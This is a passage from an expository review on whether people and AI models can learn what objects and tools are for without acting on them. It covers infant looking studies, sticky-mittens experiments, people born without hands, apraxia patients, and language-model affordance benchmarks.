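Here $U$ is how worthwhile the action is for the character, $P$ is the probability of each outcome, $R$ is how good or bad that outcome is, and $C$ is the effort involved. Suppose a jump succeeds 90% of the time, success is worth 10 and the effort counts as 1. If a fall counts as −5 in a shallow trench and −50 in a deep one, the shallow jump is worth 7.5 and the deep jump 3. An infant who reasoned this way would understand a hazard as something that could cause harm even when it hasn't. The looking times are consistent with either version.

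This sensitivity appears at about the age when infants start to stand and walk. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants may learn it from their own movement, or from how their caregivers react when they are near an edge. Only the first explanation would support the view that learners must act, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

### What infants expect of containers

Infants know something about containers long before they can put one thing inside another. Hespos and Baillargeon (2001), in *Reasoning about containment events in very young infants*, showed 3.5-month-olds an object that moved down into a container. For some infants the container had a wide opening, and for others its top was closed, so the object seemed to pass through it. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. Further experiments extended the results to infants of 2.5 months, who can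 hardly reach for a cup.

Infants' knowledge has odd gaps, however. In *Infants' Knowledge about Occlusion and Containment Events*, Hespos and Baillargeon tested whether infants expect a tall object to stick out above something short. At 4.5 months, infants noticed something was wrong when a tall object disappeared completely behind a short screen, but not when it disappeared completely inside a short container. The table gives the average looking times that Hespos and Baillargeon reported.

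| Where the object went | Possible event (tall screen or container) | Impossible event (short screen or container) |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a screen, younger infants | 26.7 seconds | 34.2 seconds |
| Inside a container, younger infants | 31.7 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| Inside a container, about 7 months | 35.2 seconds | 44.5 seconds |

In *Infants' Physical World*, Baillargeon explains such gaps by proposing that infants learn about each type of event separately. They form categories such as occlusion, containment and covering, and gradually learn which features matter in each. At about a year old, infants normally begin to take account of height when a cover comes down over an object. In teaching experiments, Baillargeon and Su-hua Wang showed infants of about nine months a few demonstrations with tall and short covers, and the infants then took account of height. They had learned which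 feature mattered by watching, without handling the covers during the lesson, though by that age they had handled plenty of other things.

The origin of the earliest expectations is less clear. Baillargeon thinks that infants acquire much of their physical knowledge, while the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that they interpret events from birth using the principle that solid objects can't pass through each other. If Spelke is right, the youngest infants' success would provide little evidence about passive learning, because they would not have had to learn the principle. Their success would still be evidence against the claim that people must use containers before they can have any expectations about them.

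Some psychologists doubt that longer looking reveals an expectation, since an infant might just be looking at something that appears new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) examined this in a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants. The meta-analysis found that how new an event looks and how unexpected it is each affect looking independently, so the effect of unexpectedness isn't explained by how new the event looks.

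A more serious problem is that toddlers often fail to use what infants seem to know. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood and colleagues (2000) asked two-year-olds to find objects whose locations depended on solidity and support. The children did poorly, although much younger infants react to violations of similar principles in looking tests. Searching requires a child to predict where the object will be, remember that location and control an action, whereas a looking test only requires a reaction to an outcome. A video model might have the same limitation if it detects violations in a film of an impossible event but can't predict where an object will go.

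These studies also cover only part of the concept of a container. They show that infants have expectations about openings, walls and heights, but not that infants know what people use containers for. An infant who stares at an object passing through a lid may not know that a jar is for storing food.

### Sticky mittens

Amy Needham and colleagues let infants of about three months pick up toys before they could grasp. They put Velcro-covered mittens on the infants and gave them toys with matching Velcro patches, so an infant could pick up a toy by swatting at it. Families practised for ten minutes a day over two weeks. In the original study, published in 2002, trained infants then made about seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained infants.

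A later study by Klaus Libertus and Needham added a group that mostly watched. In this group, parents moved the toys and touched them to the infants' hands, but the infants did not pick them up. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reports that the share of time infants spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% in the active group and from 5% to 12% in the watching group. Both groups more than doubled their time, and the active group started from a much higher level. Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed the 17 studies that followed the original and judged the evidence for better reaching to be weak.

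One of those studies, *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, found an advantage for the non-sticky kind. In it, 24 infants trained with one kind or the other for 16 days. By the end, only the non-sticky group touched the toy while looking at it significantly more often than untrained infants did. This is evidence against the idea that infants learn to reach by successfully picking things up, though active practice may still help.

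Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) then ran a larger test with 96 three-month-olds in Sweden, reported in *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*. They committed to their main analyses in advance and tracked the infants' hands with motion sensors. One group trained with sticky mittens, one watched their parents move the toys, and one did neither. Across the three groups, the average number of trials in which infants reached rose from 2.5 to 4.0 out of eight. The groups improved at about the same rate, and neither kind of training made a significant difference. The infants seem to have been improving anyway as they grew.

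Sticky mittens have a better-supported effect on how infants understand other people's reaching. In the usual test, which Amanda Woodward devised, infants watch a person repeatedly reach for a bear and ignore a ball. The toys then swap places. Six-month-olds look longer if the person now reaches for the ball than if she reaches for the bear in its new place, which suggests that they took the bear to be her goal. Three-month-olds normally show no difference, but they do after a few minutes with sticky mittens. In *Learning from their own actions*, Sarah Gerson and Woodward compared 30 infants who used the mittens with 30 who only watched, and found the effect only in those who had used them. The effect didn't carry over to different toys. Van den Berg and Gredebäck counted six independent studies with broadly similar effects. This pattern is strange because the mittens were supposed to improve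 understanding by improving reaching.

There may be a simpler explanation. When a person always reaches for the same toy in the same place, an observer can't tell whether he wants the toy or has some reason to reach there. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, suggest that three-month-olds understand reaching as purposeful but have no firm expectation about whether the goal is the toy or the place. One group of 24 infants watched a person reach for the same toy in two different places. They then looked longer when he reached for a different toy (13.2 seconds) than when he reached for the original toy in a new place (9.5 seconds). Another group of 24 watched him reach for different toys in the same place, and looked longer when he then reached somewhere new (13.2 seconds against 7.3). When he had always reached for the same toy in the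 same place, infants looked equally long at both events.

None of these infants could reach for objects, so they must have made the inference without having performed the action they were watching. They did not draw the same conclusion in a further experiment where a hand fell passively onto the toy, so they were not responding merely to a hand landing on it. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) had earlier studied 152 infants too young to reach. In those experiments, infants expected a person to reach efficiently if her touch made an object light up and produce sounds, but not if the object did so when her hand stopped short of it.

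Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) likewise note in *Exploring infant action processing* that mittens may help because of the information infants gain from acting, rather than the movement itself. An infant whose mitten picks up a toy sees clearly that contact moves the toy. Woo and colleagues' results suggest that well-chosen observations can supply similar information. This matches the causal argument that a few informative variations in recordings can settle a question about which many repetitions of an ambiguous scene teach little. But these experiments concern why someone reaches, and they don't show that watching could teach an infant to close her fingers around a toy.

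### Learning fear by watching

Learning to avoid a hazard by trial is risky, but human infants can also use a parent's face to decide what to do. In a 1985 study by James Sorce, Campos and colleagues, one-year-olds came to a visual cliff with an apparent drop of only about 30 cm, which left them unsure whether to cross. When their mothers looked happy, 14 of 19 infants crossed. When their mothers looked afraid, none of 17 did. The infants could all move around by themselves, so they already had some experience of edges, but their mothers' expressions still changed whether they crossed this one.

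In a 1984 experiment, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues found longer-lasting effects in rhesus monkeys. Monkeys raised in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while those raised in laboratories usually aren't. The researchers let six young laboratory-raised monkeys watch their wild-born parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six quickly acquired an intense fear of snakes without being bitten or seeing another monkey bitten, and they were still afraid three months later.

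Cook and Mineka later obtained the effect with video alone. They edited recordings so that the same frightened monkey appeared to react to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in another. Monkeys that watched the first version came to fear toy snakes, but those that watched the second did not come to fear flowers. Monkeys similarly learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. They seem to have been predisposed to learn about certain dangers, and neither monkeys nor humans can have evolved a similar predisposition for bleach or trailing cables.

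The monkeys mainly acquired a motivation to avoid what they feared. They were right to fear snakes but showed no sign of knowing why, and they also feared harmless toys. They could already feel fear, and watching the videos taught them to fear something new. A model trained on the same videos could predict which objects frighten monkeys without being frightened itself, and that prediction might be all someone needs when asking it for a floor free of hazards.

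Observation can also teach an animal to treat a hazard as safe. In another experiment, Mineka and Cook let eight monkeys watch others behave calmly around snakes, then showed them monkeys that reacted to snakes with fear. Six of the eight did not acquire a significant fear of snakes.

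## What people know about tools they cannot use

If people build the concept of a hammer from the experience of hammering, adults who have never been able to hammer should lack part of that concept. Some people are born without hands or arms, and others lose the ability to use tools after a stroke. Researchers can ask most of them what they know, whereas with infants they have to infer it from where the infants look.

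### People born without hands

In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) tested two people born with severely reduced upper limbs. One, a 53-year-old man, has no left arm and a short right arm that ends in two fingers. He writes, types and eats with his feet, but says he can't use a hammer or a saw. The other, a 47-year-old woman, has very short arms and few fingers. She drives but can't use a needle or a shovel.

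The man and the woman both read French verbs on a screen and said as quickly as possible whether each one referred to a concrete action or an abstract one, such as hoping. They then said which of the concrete actions they had performed. The analysis covered 156 concrete verbs for the man, who had performed 116 of the actions, and 158 for the woman, who had performed 130. A comparison group of 20 adults with typical arms had performed all of the actions.

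If performing an action helps someone understand the word for it, the man and the woman should have done worse on verbs for actions they had never performed. Those verbs were also slightly harder to picture, which slows everyone down, so the researchers looked at whether the gap was larger than it was for the comparison group. They combined speed and accuracy in one score, on which lower is better:

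$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean response time}}{\text{proportion correct}}$$

The man's advantage for actions he had performed was smaller than that of five of the nine adults matched to him, and the woman's was smaller than that of five of her eleven. Both advantages were near the middle of the normal range, and neither person seemed to benefit from having performed an action.

With only two people, the estimates are imprecise. Vannuscorps and Caramazza calculated that 64% of people with typical arms would show a larger advantage than the man, but the true figure could be anywhere from 27% to 92%, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The task is also easy, since someone can tell that shovelling is a concrete action without knowing how to hold a shovel. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that response times in this task depend on how much a person knows about a word. Even so, the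 result is better evidence of how readily the meaning of "shovel" comes to mind than of how detailed that meaning is.

Vannuscorps studied objects more directly in his doctoral thesis. He tested how a person born without upper limbs, and patients with brain damage, recognised and understood objects that people use with their hands. He concluded that someone can understand such an object efficiently without a motor representation of it, which is what the motor system stores when a person learns how to move to use it. The one exception he found concerned actions rather than objects. When people could not see someone else's action clearly, they needed their own motor representations to understand it.

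Other studies have found differences in how people born without hands think about hands. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants judge whether a rotated picture shows a left or a right hand. People born without one or both hands typically take about a second longer than other people. In one study they also had worse short-term memory for actions. But when they watch someone else's hand at work, they look ahead to where it is going, as other people do. These results roughly fit the mixed view's prediction that people who cannot act will know what objects are for but know less about how to handle them, although the deficits are modest.

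### Tools in the feet

One objection is that these people do use tools. The man in the verb study holds a fork with his foot, and he may have learned enough from forks and pens to understand hammers. The study counted an action as performed whichever limb the person had used, which answers part of this objection. But it can't rule out that experience with some tools helped him understand others.

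Skill with a tool also seems to transfer easily from one limb to another. Osiurak, Lesourd and colleagues (2018), in *Tool Use and Generalized Motor Programs*, asked ten students to hammer a wooden nail, sweep up sawdust and paint with a roller. The students had only ever used such tools with their right hand, but now used the right foot first, then the right elbow, the left hand and the right hand. On average they drove the nail in 1.6 cm with the foot and 2.5 cm with the right hand. The differences between limbs were not statistically significant, though with ten people only a large difference would have been. Students who moved the hammer faster with the right hand also tended to move it faster with the foot (a correlation of 0.96).

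This counts against the theory that the brain stores knowledge of tools as programs for moving the hand. It also strengthens the reply about feet, because if skill transfers this easily, people may be able to learn with a foot most of what they could learn with a hand. Studies of people born without hands therefore show that nobody needs hands to learn about tools, but not whether people need to act in some other way. Osiurak and colleagues also made the task easier by fixing the tools to the foot with a snowboard binding, so the students didn't have to grip anything. A household robot has to grip its tools, which is often the hard part of using them.

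Allen (2021) tried to keep physical differences between people from affecting the comparison. Someone with two hands can steady a jar with one and twist the lid with the other, while someone with one hand may have to hold the jar against their body. In Allen's computer game, everyone has the same options. The player places a tool in a scene, and the program shows what happens. People with fewer than two hands can solve unfamiliar physical problems in this game. But players can try something and see the result, so the game doesn't test learning without acting either.

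### What a brain scan leaves open

When people look at pictures of tools, brain areas involved in movement often become active. Some psychologists take this as evidence that people understand a tool by simulating its use, which means mentally running through the movements without making them. But the activity could be a result of understanding rather than its cause. A person may recognise a hammer first and only then think of swinging it, and the scan would look much the same. On the grounding-by-interaction account, which Caramazza helped to develop, activity spreads from an abstract concept to the motor system in roughly this way.

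Ostarek and Bottini distinguish three possibilities: simulation may be necessary for understanding, may help when it is available, or may make no difference. Activity in the motor areas is compatible with all three. To choose between them, researchers have to find out what happens to understanding when simulation is missing or disrupted.

Activity in the brain areas that respond to pictures of tools may not concern handling. In *Hand-Selective Visual Regions Represent How to Grasp 3D Tools* (2021), Knights, Mansfield and colleagues scanned people as they grasped a plastic knife, spoon and pizza cutter, sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the working end. The researchers could tell whether the grasp was suitable for using the tool from activity in areas that respond to pictures of hands, but not from activity in the areas that respond to pictures of tools.

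Scans of people born without hands avoid one of these problems, because the brain activity can't come from memories of using their own hands. In most people, one part of the visual cortex responds to pictures of both hands and tools. Ella Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza scanned five people born without hands and found the same overlap in four of them, according to Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017). Two of the five also had an overlap between feet and tools. This might reflect a lifetime of using their feet, but one person with hands had the same overlap.

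Striem-Amit suggested that the overlap between hands and tools may develop without any experience. However, all five people had grown up seeing other people's hands hold tools, so the overlap could have developed from watching. She has said she would like to scan the families of people who use tools with their feet, since relatives have watched this for years without doing it.

Later studies from her group had similar results. Moon, Martinez-Addiego and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part*, scanned seven people born without hands and 18 others while they watched someone use tools with a hand or a foot. In both groups, activity in several brain areas distinguished simple from complex tool use, whichever limb was used. Martinez-Addiego, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-type mapping principles extend beyond evolutionarily conserved actions*,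 found a similar pattern in higher-level motor areas when participants used the tools themselves. Moon and colleagues conclude that motor experience is not necessary for core action understanding. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their evidence, because their participants only watched, and similar brain activity doesn't guarantee similar understanding.

Ostarek and Bottini accept that simulating movements is not strictly necessary for understanding actions, but they point out that people born without hands could simulate what an action looks like. They cite a meta-analysis in which thinking about actions consistently activated areas around those that process visual motion, but not the motor areas. If understanding an action depends mainly on having seen it, video could supply much of what a learner needs.

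### Learning new tools by watching

Adults have used so many tools that it is hard to separate what they learned by handling them from what they learned by watching. One solution is to invent new tools. For *Observed Manipulation Enhances Left Fronto-Parietal Activations in the Processing of Unfamiliar Tools*, Rüther, Tettamanti and colleagues (2014) built 36 tools from a children's construction toy. Each had one of six functions, such as pulling or separating small objects like plastic cups and table tennis balls.

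Nineteen students attended three training sessions of about 80 to 90 minutes on different days. For 12 of the tools, an experimenter named the function, demonstrated the tool while describing each step, then kept using it for 90 seconds while the student counted the repetitions. For another 12, the experimenter named the function but did not show how the tool worked, and the student spent 90 seconds describing its shape. The students did not see the last 12 during training. They never touched any of the tools, so the training with demonstrations was close to what a model gets from narrated video.

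Before and after training, the students lay in a scanner and judged whether two photographs taken from different angles showed the same tool. After training, pictures of the demonstrated tools produced more activity than pictures of untrained tools in areas at the front and side of the left hemisphere associated with using tools. The frontal areas also responded more to the demonstrated tools than to those the students had only looked at, but the parietal area, further back, showed no significant difference between the two. Tools the students had only looked at produced no more activity than untrained ones anywhere in the brain.

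Rüther and colleagues had no group that handled the tools, so they compared their results with two earlier training studies. In those studies, learning to manipulate unfamiliar objects increased activity in frontal and parietal areas when people later saw pictures of the objects, but visual exploration alone did not. Watching a demonstration thus seems to have an effect similar in kind to that of handling. Because the comparison is between separate experiments, it does not show whether the two effects are equally large.

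Words may be enough to produce part of the effect. Rüther and colleagues describe another experiment in which people learned either to tie knots or to name them. Learning to tie knots changed how parietal areas on both sides of the brain responded to pictures of knots. Learning their names also changed the response in one parietal area on the left.

The study provides little evidence of what the students knew about the tools. Their speed and accuracy at matching photographs improved equally for all three sets of tools, and no one asked them to use a tool or choose one for a new job. They were also slightly worse at remembering how they had been trained on the demonstrated tools, identifying 9.5 of the 12 on average, compared with 10.9 of those they had only looked at. The students had hands and two decades of experience with other objects, so a demonstration could remind them of movements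 they already knew. A model trained without action would have no such movements to draw on when given the same demonstration.

### Losing the use and keeping the purpose

Brain damage can show what understanding depends on, which scans of healthy people cannot. After a left-hemisphere stroke, many people develop limb apraxia, a difficulty with skilled actions that weakness alone doesn't explain. Some patients misuse familiar tools, for example by trying to cut paper with closed scissors.

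*Controversies over the mechanisms underlying the crucial role of the left fronto-parietal areas* (Gainotti, 2013) reviews studies in which some patients had much more trouble using objects than naming them or saying what they were for. One man with extensive damage to the left hemisphere had severe difficulty producing actions and had lost much of his knowledge about actions, but he still knew a fair amount about objects. These findings count against the idea that people must simulate using a tool to understand it, because patients who lost the movements would then lose the concept too.

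This pattern alone might mean only that using a tool is harder than describing it, so that damage affects use first. Researchers therefore look for patients with the reverse pattern, which would complete a double dissociation. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, come close. Rüther and colleagues describe patients who no longer knew the proper use of tools but could still work out a use from their structure. A patient with corticobasal degeneration affecting the parietal cortex performed no better than chance on such mechanical problems. However, Gainotti notes that semantic dementia can also severely impair tool use.

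The ability to make the gesture that goes with a tool can be separate from knowledge of that gesture. *A double dissociation between tool-gesture production and knowledge* is about this difference. Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) compared how well 131 stroke patients produced and recognised actions, and found that damage to some brain areas affected one ability more than the other.

A double dissociation is good evidence that an adult can keep either ability without the other. It doesn't show that anyone could have acquired them separately, because most of these patients may have learned what scissors were for by cutting with them. People who have never been able to perform an action provide better evidence about learning, but there are few of them, and researchers have tested them mostly on recognition and word meaning.

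### Movements, categories or mechanics

These findings do not fit well with the strong version of embodiment, which holds that understanding a tool requires simulating its use. Gainotti notes that most of the support for this version comes from brain scans, and that the evidence from brain damage mostly contradicts it. A weaker version, which holds that handling a tool contributes to what a person knows about it, remains plausible, and few researchers deny it.

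Caramazza and others argue for a domain-specific account, in which natural selection gave the brain separate circuits for categories that mattered to survival, such as animals, plant foods, other people and tools. In a later version, these circuits arise from innate connections, for example between visual areas that respond to tools and areas that control the hand. This would explain why brain responses to hands and tools overlap normally in people born without hands. It would also explain why areas specialised for tools develop in people blind from birth, as reported in *The Representation of Tools in Left Parietal Cortex Is Independent of Visual Experience*.

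Gainotti thinks experience explains the categories better than innate circuits do. Patients who lose knowledge of tools often lose knowledge of body parts as well, and those who lose knowledge of living things often lose knowledge of musical instruments. We would not expect these pairings if the brain had innate circuits for tools and animals. They make sense if people know tools and body parts largely through touch and movement, and animals and instruments largely through shape and sound.

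The psychologist François Osiurak has a different explanation, which he calls technical reasoning. He argues that people first use general knowledge of physical properties to imagine the mechanical event they want, such as a hard, heavy head driving a nail into wood. They then find a movement that will produce it, and almost any limb might do. This explains why the students could hammer with a foot on their first attempt. In *Apraxia of tool use is not a matter of affordances* (2013), Osiurak questions whether apraxia is mainly a loss of knowledge about how to manipulate tools. A patient who tries to cut with closed scissors may instead have lost the ability to work out what the blades would do.

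Some evidence from patients supports this. Rüther and colleagues cite a finding that parietal damage affects the use of novel tools more than familiar ones, as one would expect if the damaged area helped people reason about mechanics. *Pantomime of tool use* describes a meta-analysis of brain scans, which found that judging how a hand should hold a tool and judging how the tool should act on an object activated different parts of the left parietal lobe.

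Technical reasoning reveals a tool's affordances better than its functions. A person could work out from a watering can's walls and base that it would hold soup, but not that it belongs in the garden. The patients with semantic dementia who could reason about a tool's structure after forgetting its proper use seem to have kept their knowledge of affordances and lost much of their knowledge of functions.

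### From missing hands to missing bodies

People can understand words and objects associated with actions they have never performed, so a model's lack of hands does not by itself show that it can't know what a shovel does. Osiurak's theory of technical reasoning also makes it more plausible that a model could learn this from text and video, which contain a great deal about weight, rigidity and sharp edges. But the theory describes how people reason about these properties and doesn't explain how they first learn about them. People may learn much of this by pushing and lifting things.

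The people in these studies had all acted on the world. The man who can't use a hammer has spent his life choosing actions and seeing what they do, and he can feel with his feet whether something is heavy or slippery. That experience could have taught him causal facts that recordings often leave undetermined. A direct test of the action-required view would need someone who had never controlled any movement, and none of these studies included such a person.

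Human senses also make up for one another. People born without hands have watched others use tools, and the blind adults in Bedny's studies could pick objects up. A text-only model can do neither, and a video model can only watch. People may also start with evolved connections between seeing and acting. A model starts without them, though it can train on far more examples than any person will ever see.

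A patient with apraxia may explain correctly what scissors are for and still be unable to cut with them. This is also a reason to test a robot's knowledge of a tool separately from its ability to use it.

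## What language models know about the uses of objects

A language model trained only on text has never moved or touched anything, which makes it a stricter test of learning without action than a person born without hands. Researchers can also ask it as many questions as they like, but it is hard to find questions that it can't answer from memory.

### Drying wet feet with a shirt

In 2000, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson published a test meant to get around this problem. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with newer models. In one of the 18 scenarios, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and needs something to dry his feet. Depending on the version, he uses his towel, his shirt or his glasses. The towel is the usual choice and the shirt would work, but the glasses would be useless. People rate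 the shirt as much more sensible than the glasses, although they have probably never read about anyone drying their feet with either.

Glenberg and Robertson compared people with Latent Semantic Analysis, an early program that estimates how closely two pieces of text are related from the contexts in which their words occur. They chose the objects so that the program would rate the shirt and the glasses as equally unrelated to the rest of the scenario, which guaranteed that it would fail the test. The study showed that people use some information that this program lacked, but a better program might find that information in text.

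Jones and colleagues tried BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3, three language models released between 2018 and 2020. They measured each model's surprisal at the object's name:

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the name in that context. If a model gave "shirt" a probability of 1 in 64 and "glasses" 1 in 1,024, their surprisals would be 6 and 10. Only GPT-3, by far the largest of the three, had reliably higher surprisal for the useless objects than for the useful ones.

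The researchers also had 123 students rate the scenarios from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Whether the object suited the action accounted for 34% of the variation in their ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal accounted for 13%. The students also rated using the towel as more sensible than using the shirt, a difference that GPT-3's surprisal did not reflect.

Surprisal may understate what a model knows, because it measures how likely someone is to write a sentence, not whether the action it describes would work. A model could have learned that cotton absorbs water and still give "shirt" a low probability, since people rarely write about drying their feet with one. Jones and colleagues also noted that GPT-3's lack of a body may explain the gap, but that it may equally have lacked innate concepts, deliberate reasoning or somewhere to keep intermediate results. They cite an earlier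 experiment on the same scenarios by Johns and Jones (a different Jones), who added people's ratings of perceptual features to a program based on word statistics. The program then ranked the towel first, the shirt second and the glasses last. At least some of the missing information was therefore perceptual, and a learner could get it without acting.

Later models also struggled with more ordinary questions. In *TEXT2AFFORD*, Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked which of 15 actions, such as lifting, throwing or sitting on it, a person could perform on an object mentioned in a sentence. Context matters because someone can eat an apple in a tree but not an apple logo. Language models including Llama 3 and ChatGPT were right less than 55% of the time, whereas three untrained people were right about 88% of the time on a sample. Even the people who wrote the answers were sometimes unsure,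 and some asked whether a kitten counts as something a person can throw. A person can throw a kitten but shouldn't, so the answer depends on whether the question is about ability or acceptable behaviour.

All of these models are now obsolete, and their scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested tool innovation by asking people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass in most people's minds and in most texts, but only the teapot has a round edge to trace. Adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. When asked only which object goes best with the compass, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

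Yiu and her co-authors suggested that learning from text may not be enough for tool innovation. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) interpret the same figures differently in *Reasoning about Affordances*, noting that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate with tools.

Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems with four options each, including two objects that are associated with the missing tool but won't do its job. In their first experiment, 100 adults averaged just under 86%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower than the adults when it had to name an object immediately. When the prompt told it to assess each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%.

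A second experiment, with 296 adults, added a harder version with nine options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Four options | Four options, each assessed first | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | not tested | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 81.0 | 65.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 55.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 52.3 | 35.3 |

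The extra options hurt people and the better models about equally. People led GPT-4o by 8.1 points with nine options. The fair comparison with four options is the first column, where people led by 6.9 points, because the researchers did not ask the models to assess all nine objects separately, as the answers would have been too long. People's lead with nine options therefore does not show that GPT-4o's success with four was fragile.

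In individual problems, GPT-3.5 tended to reason from an object's function, while the later GPT-4o tended to reason from its affordances. When the task was to carry water without a glass, GPT-4o always chose the best option, a swimming cap, while GPT-3.5 chose it 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 often mentioned that the cap was waterproof but rejected it because its purpose was to keep water out. GPT-4o reasoned that the same material would hold water in if someone turned the cap upside down. When the task was to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-4o always chose a wig because its strands could act as bristles. GPT-3.5 never did, on the grounds that a wig is not a cleaning tool.

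Both models did badly on one problem, which asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Most people (80%) chose a ruler, but the models usually chose a peeler and rejected a ruler as not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such things, it may be hard to learn that an edge too blunt for most cutting will go through a cucumber. The mixed view would predict difficulty here, since the answer depends on an amount of force that people rarely write down. But this is a single problem, and people do write about cutting soft food with wire, thread and the side of a fork, so a better model might work out the answer from text.

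The models may have read about some of these uses. The researchers wrote the problems themselves to avoid this, but concede they can't guarantee that every use was new. They think memory alone is an unlikely explanation because the older models usually knew which property the job required but failed to find it in an unfamiliar place. This argument relies partly on the models' written explanations, which may not describe how they reached their answers.

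The mop experiment described at the start is a better test of why a model gives the answers it does, because it changes one element of a scene at a time. Musker and Pavlick found evidence of the expected causal structure in GPT-4's ratings but not in GPT-3's. Psychologists had published the scenarios long before GPT-4 was trained, so its training data may have included them. Even so, in both kinds of test, models that learned mostly from recordings improved sharply within a few years without gaining any ability to handle objects.

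### The right object and the right part

A much larger test seems to show the opposite. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on about 14,000 problems that require an unusual use of a household object, such as opening a sealed box with a key. The models had to name both the object and the part to use, in this case the key's sharp tip. On average they named the right object in 51% of the problems but got both right in only 19%. The researchers conclude that models can often find a plausible object without identifying what makes it suitable.

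How the benchmark was made affects what these scores mean. GPT-5.2 generated a database of about 3,800 household objects, listing each object's parts, their properties and what someone could do with them. The properties include temporary states, since a vacuum bag can store things when empty and serve as a cushion when full. The system then picked a use from the database, and GPT-5.2 wrote a problem that this use would solve. A language model checked whether any other object or part in the scene would work better, and the system discarded problems and objects that made the official answer doubtful.

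The researchers also gave 100 of the problems to ten people with a background in science or engineering, who named the right object in 45% of the problems and both the right object and the right part in 15%. Their score dropped slightly more than the models' did, so the models' drop can't show that they lack something people gained by acting.

Qian and colleagues attribute people's low scores to having to keep so much text in mind. An object in the database has, on average, about seven parts and 108 listed properties, so a problem with 13 objects can involve around 1,400 properties. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the test is a poor measure of what people know about keys. Some official answers may also be debatable. Someone who opened the box with the key's teeth would presumably get credit for the object but not for the part. When participants reviewed the official solutions,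 they rated them 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average.

GPT-5.2 found the official object and part in only 18% of the problems, although it had written the problems and had listed the relevant uses when asked what each part of an object could do. Either it often failed to think of a use that it could have listed, or there were other good answers. The researchers tried to rule out the second possibility by having another model compare wrong answers with the official ones. That model preferred the official answer in more than 95% of cases, but the researchers had given it the official justification to read, which could have biased it.

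The benchmark's comparisons between easier and harder problems are more informative than its overall scores. Models did worse when the required use was rare in the database, while people's scores depended less on rarity. This fits the prediction that passive learners do worst where records are sparse. The result is tentative because the human sample was small and the database reflects which uses GPT-5.2 generated rather than how often people write about them.

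In another version, models had to request object descriptions one at a time, which gave them some control over what they learned, but every model's score fell. GPT-5.2 dropped from 14% to 8% on the problems used for this comparison. It answered too early, after fewer than three turns on average. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had requested the right object's description only 8% of the time.

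### Asking models what people feel and do

Some researchers ask models to rate words instead of solving problems. Xu and colleagues found that models matched people least well on bodily actions, but actions of the hand and arm were an exception. When rating how much people experience something through these actions, GPT-4 agreed with individual people at least as well as they agreed with one another. Its ratings correlated at 0.66 with people's average ratings on this scale, and at 0.88 on a separate set of ratings about grasping. The grasping ratings come closer to measuring affordances, so the overall finding about bodily actions may understate what models know about tools.

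The researchers had to reword the questions because the original instructions asked how much "you" experience something, and the models kept answering that they had no biological body. The new version asked how much human beings experience it, which a model can answer from people's reports.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether more passive training could close the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small model, by training it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. The ratings used 11 scales, six for the senses and five for parts of the body. They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

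They measured how well the model's picture of the words as a whole matched people's. Each word $i$ has a profile $v_i$, consisting of its 11 ratings, and the difference between two words is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

"Shout" and "whisper" would be close together because both involve hearing and the mouth, and both would be far from "kick". The researchers calculated the difference $D_{ij}$ for every pair of words, once from the model's ratings and once from people's, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.72 after.

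Nothing in this training involved moving or touching anything. It also can't have taught the model new facts about each of the 1,572 test words, since none of them were in the training data. The model must have combined information about those words from its earlier training with what it learned about the scales from the ratings. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from failing to express knowledge in the form the test required, rather than from lacking it. The results of training only on Dutch ratings of the senses support this interpretation. The match on English words rose to 0.58, and even the ratings for bodily actions improved, though the Dutch data didn't cover them.

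However, the model's ratings barely improved when Wu and colleagues instead trained it on multiple-choice questions about the senses. Improving a model's ratings may likewise do little to improve its answers to questions. The study didn't test whether the fine-tuned model had become better at choosing something to carry water in.

### Knowing something and thinking of it

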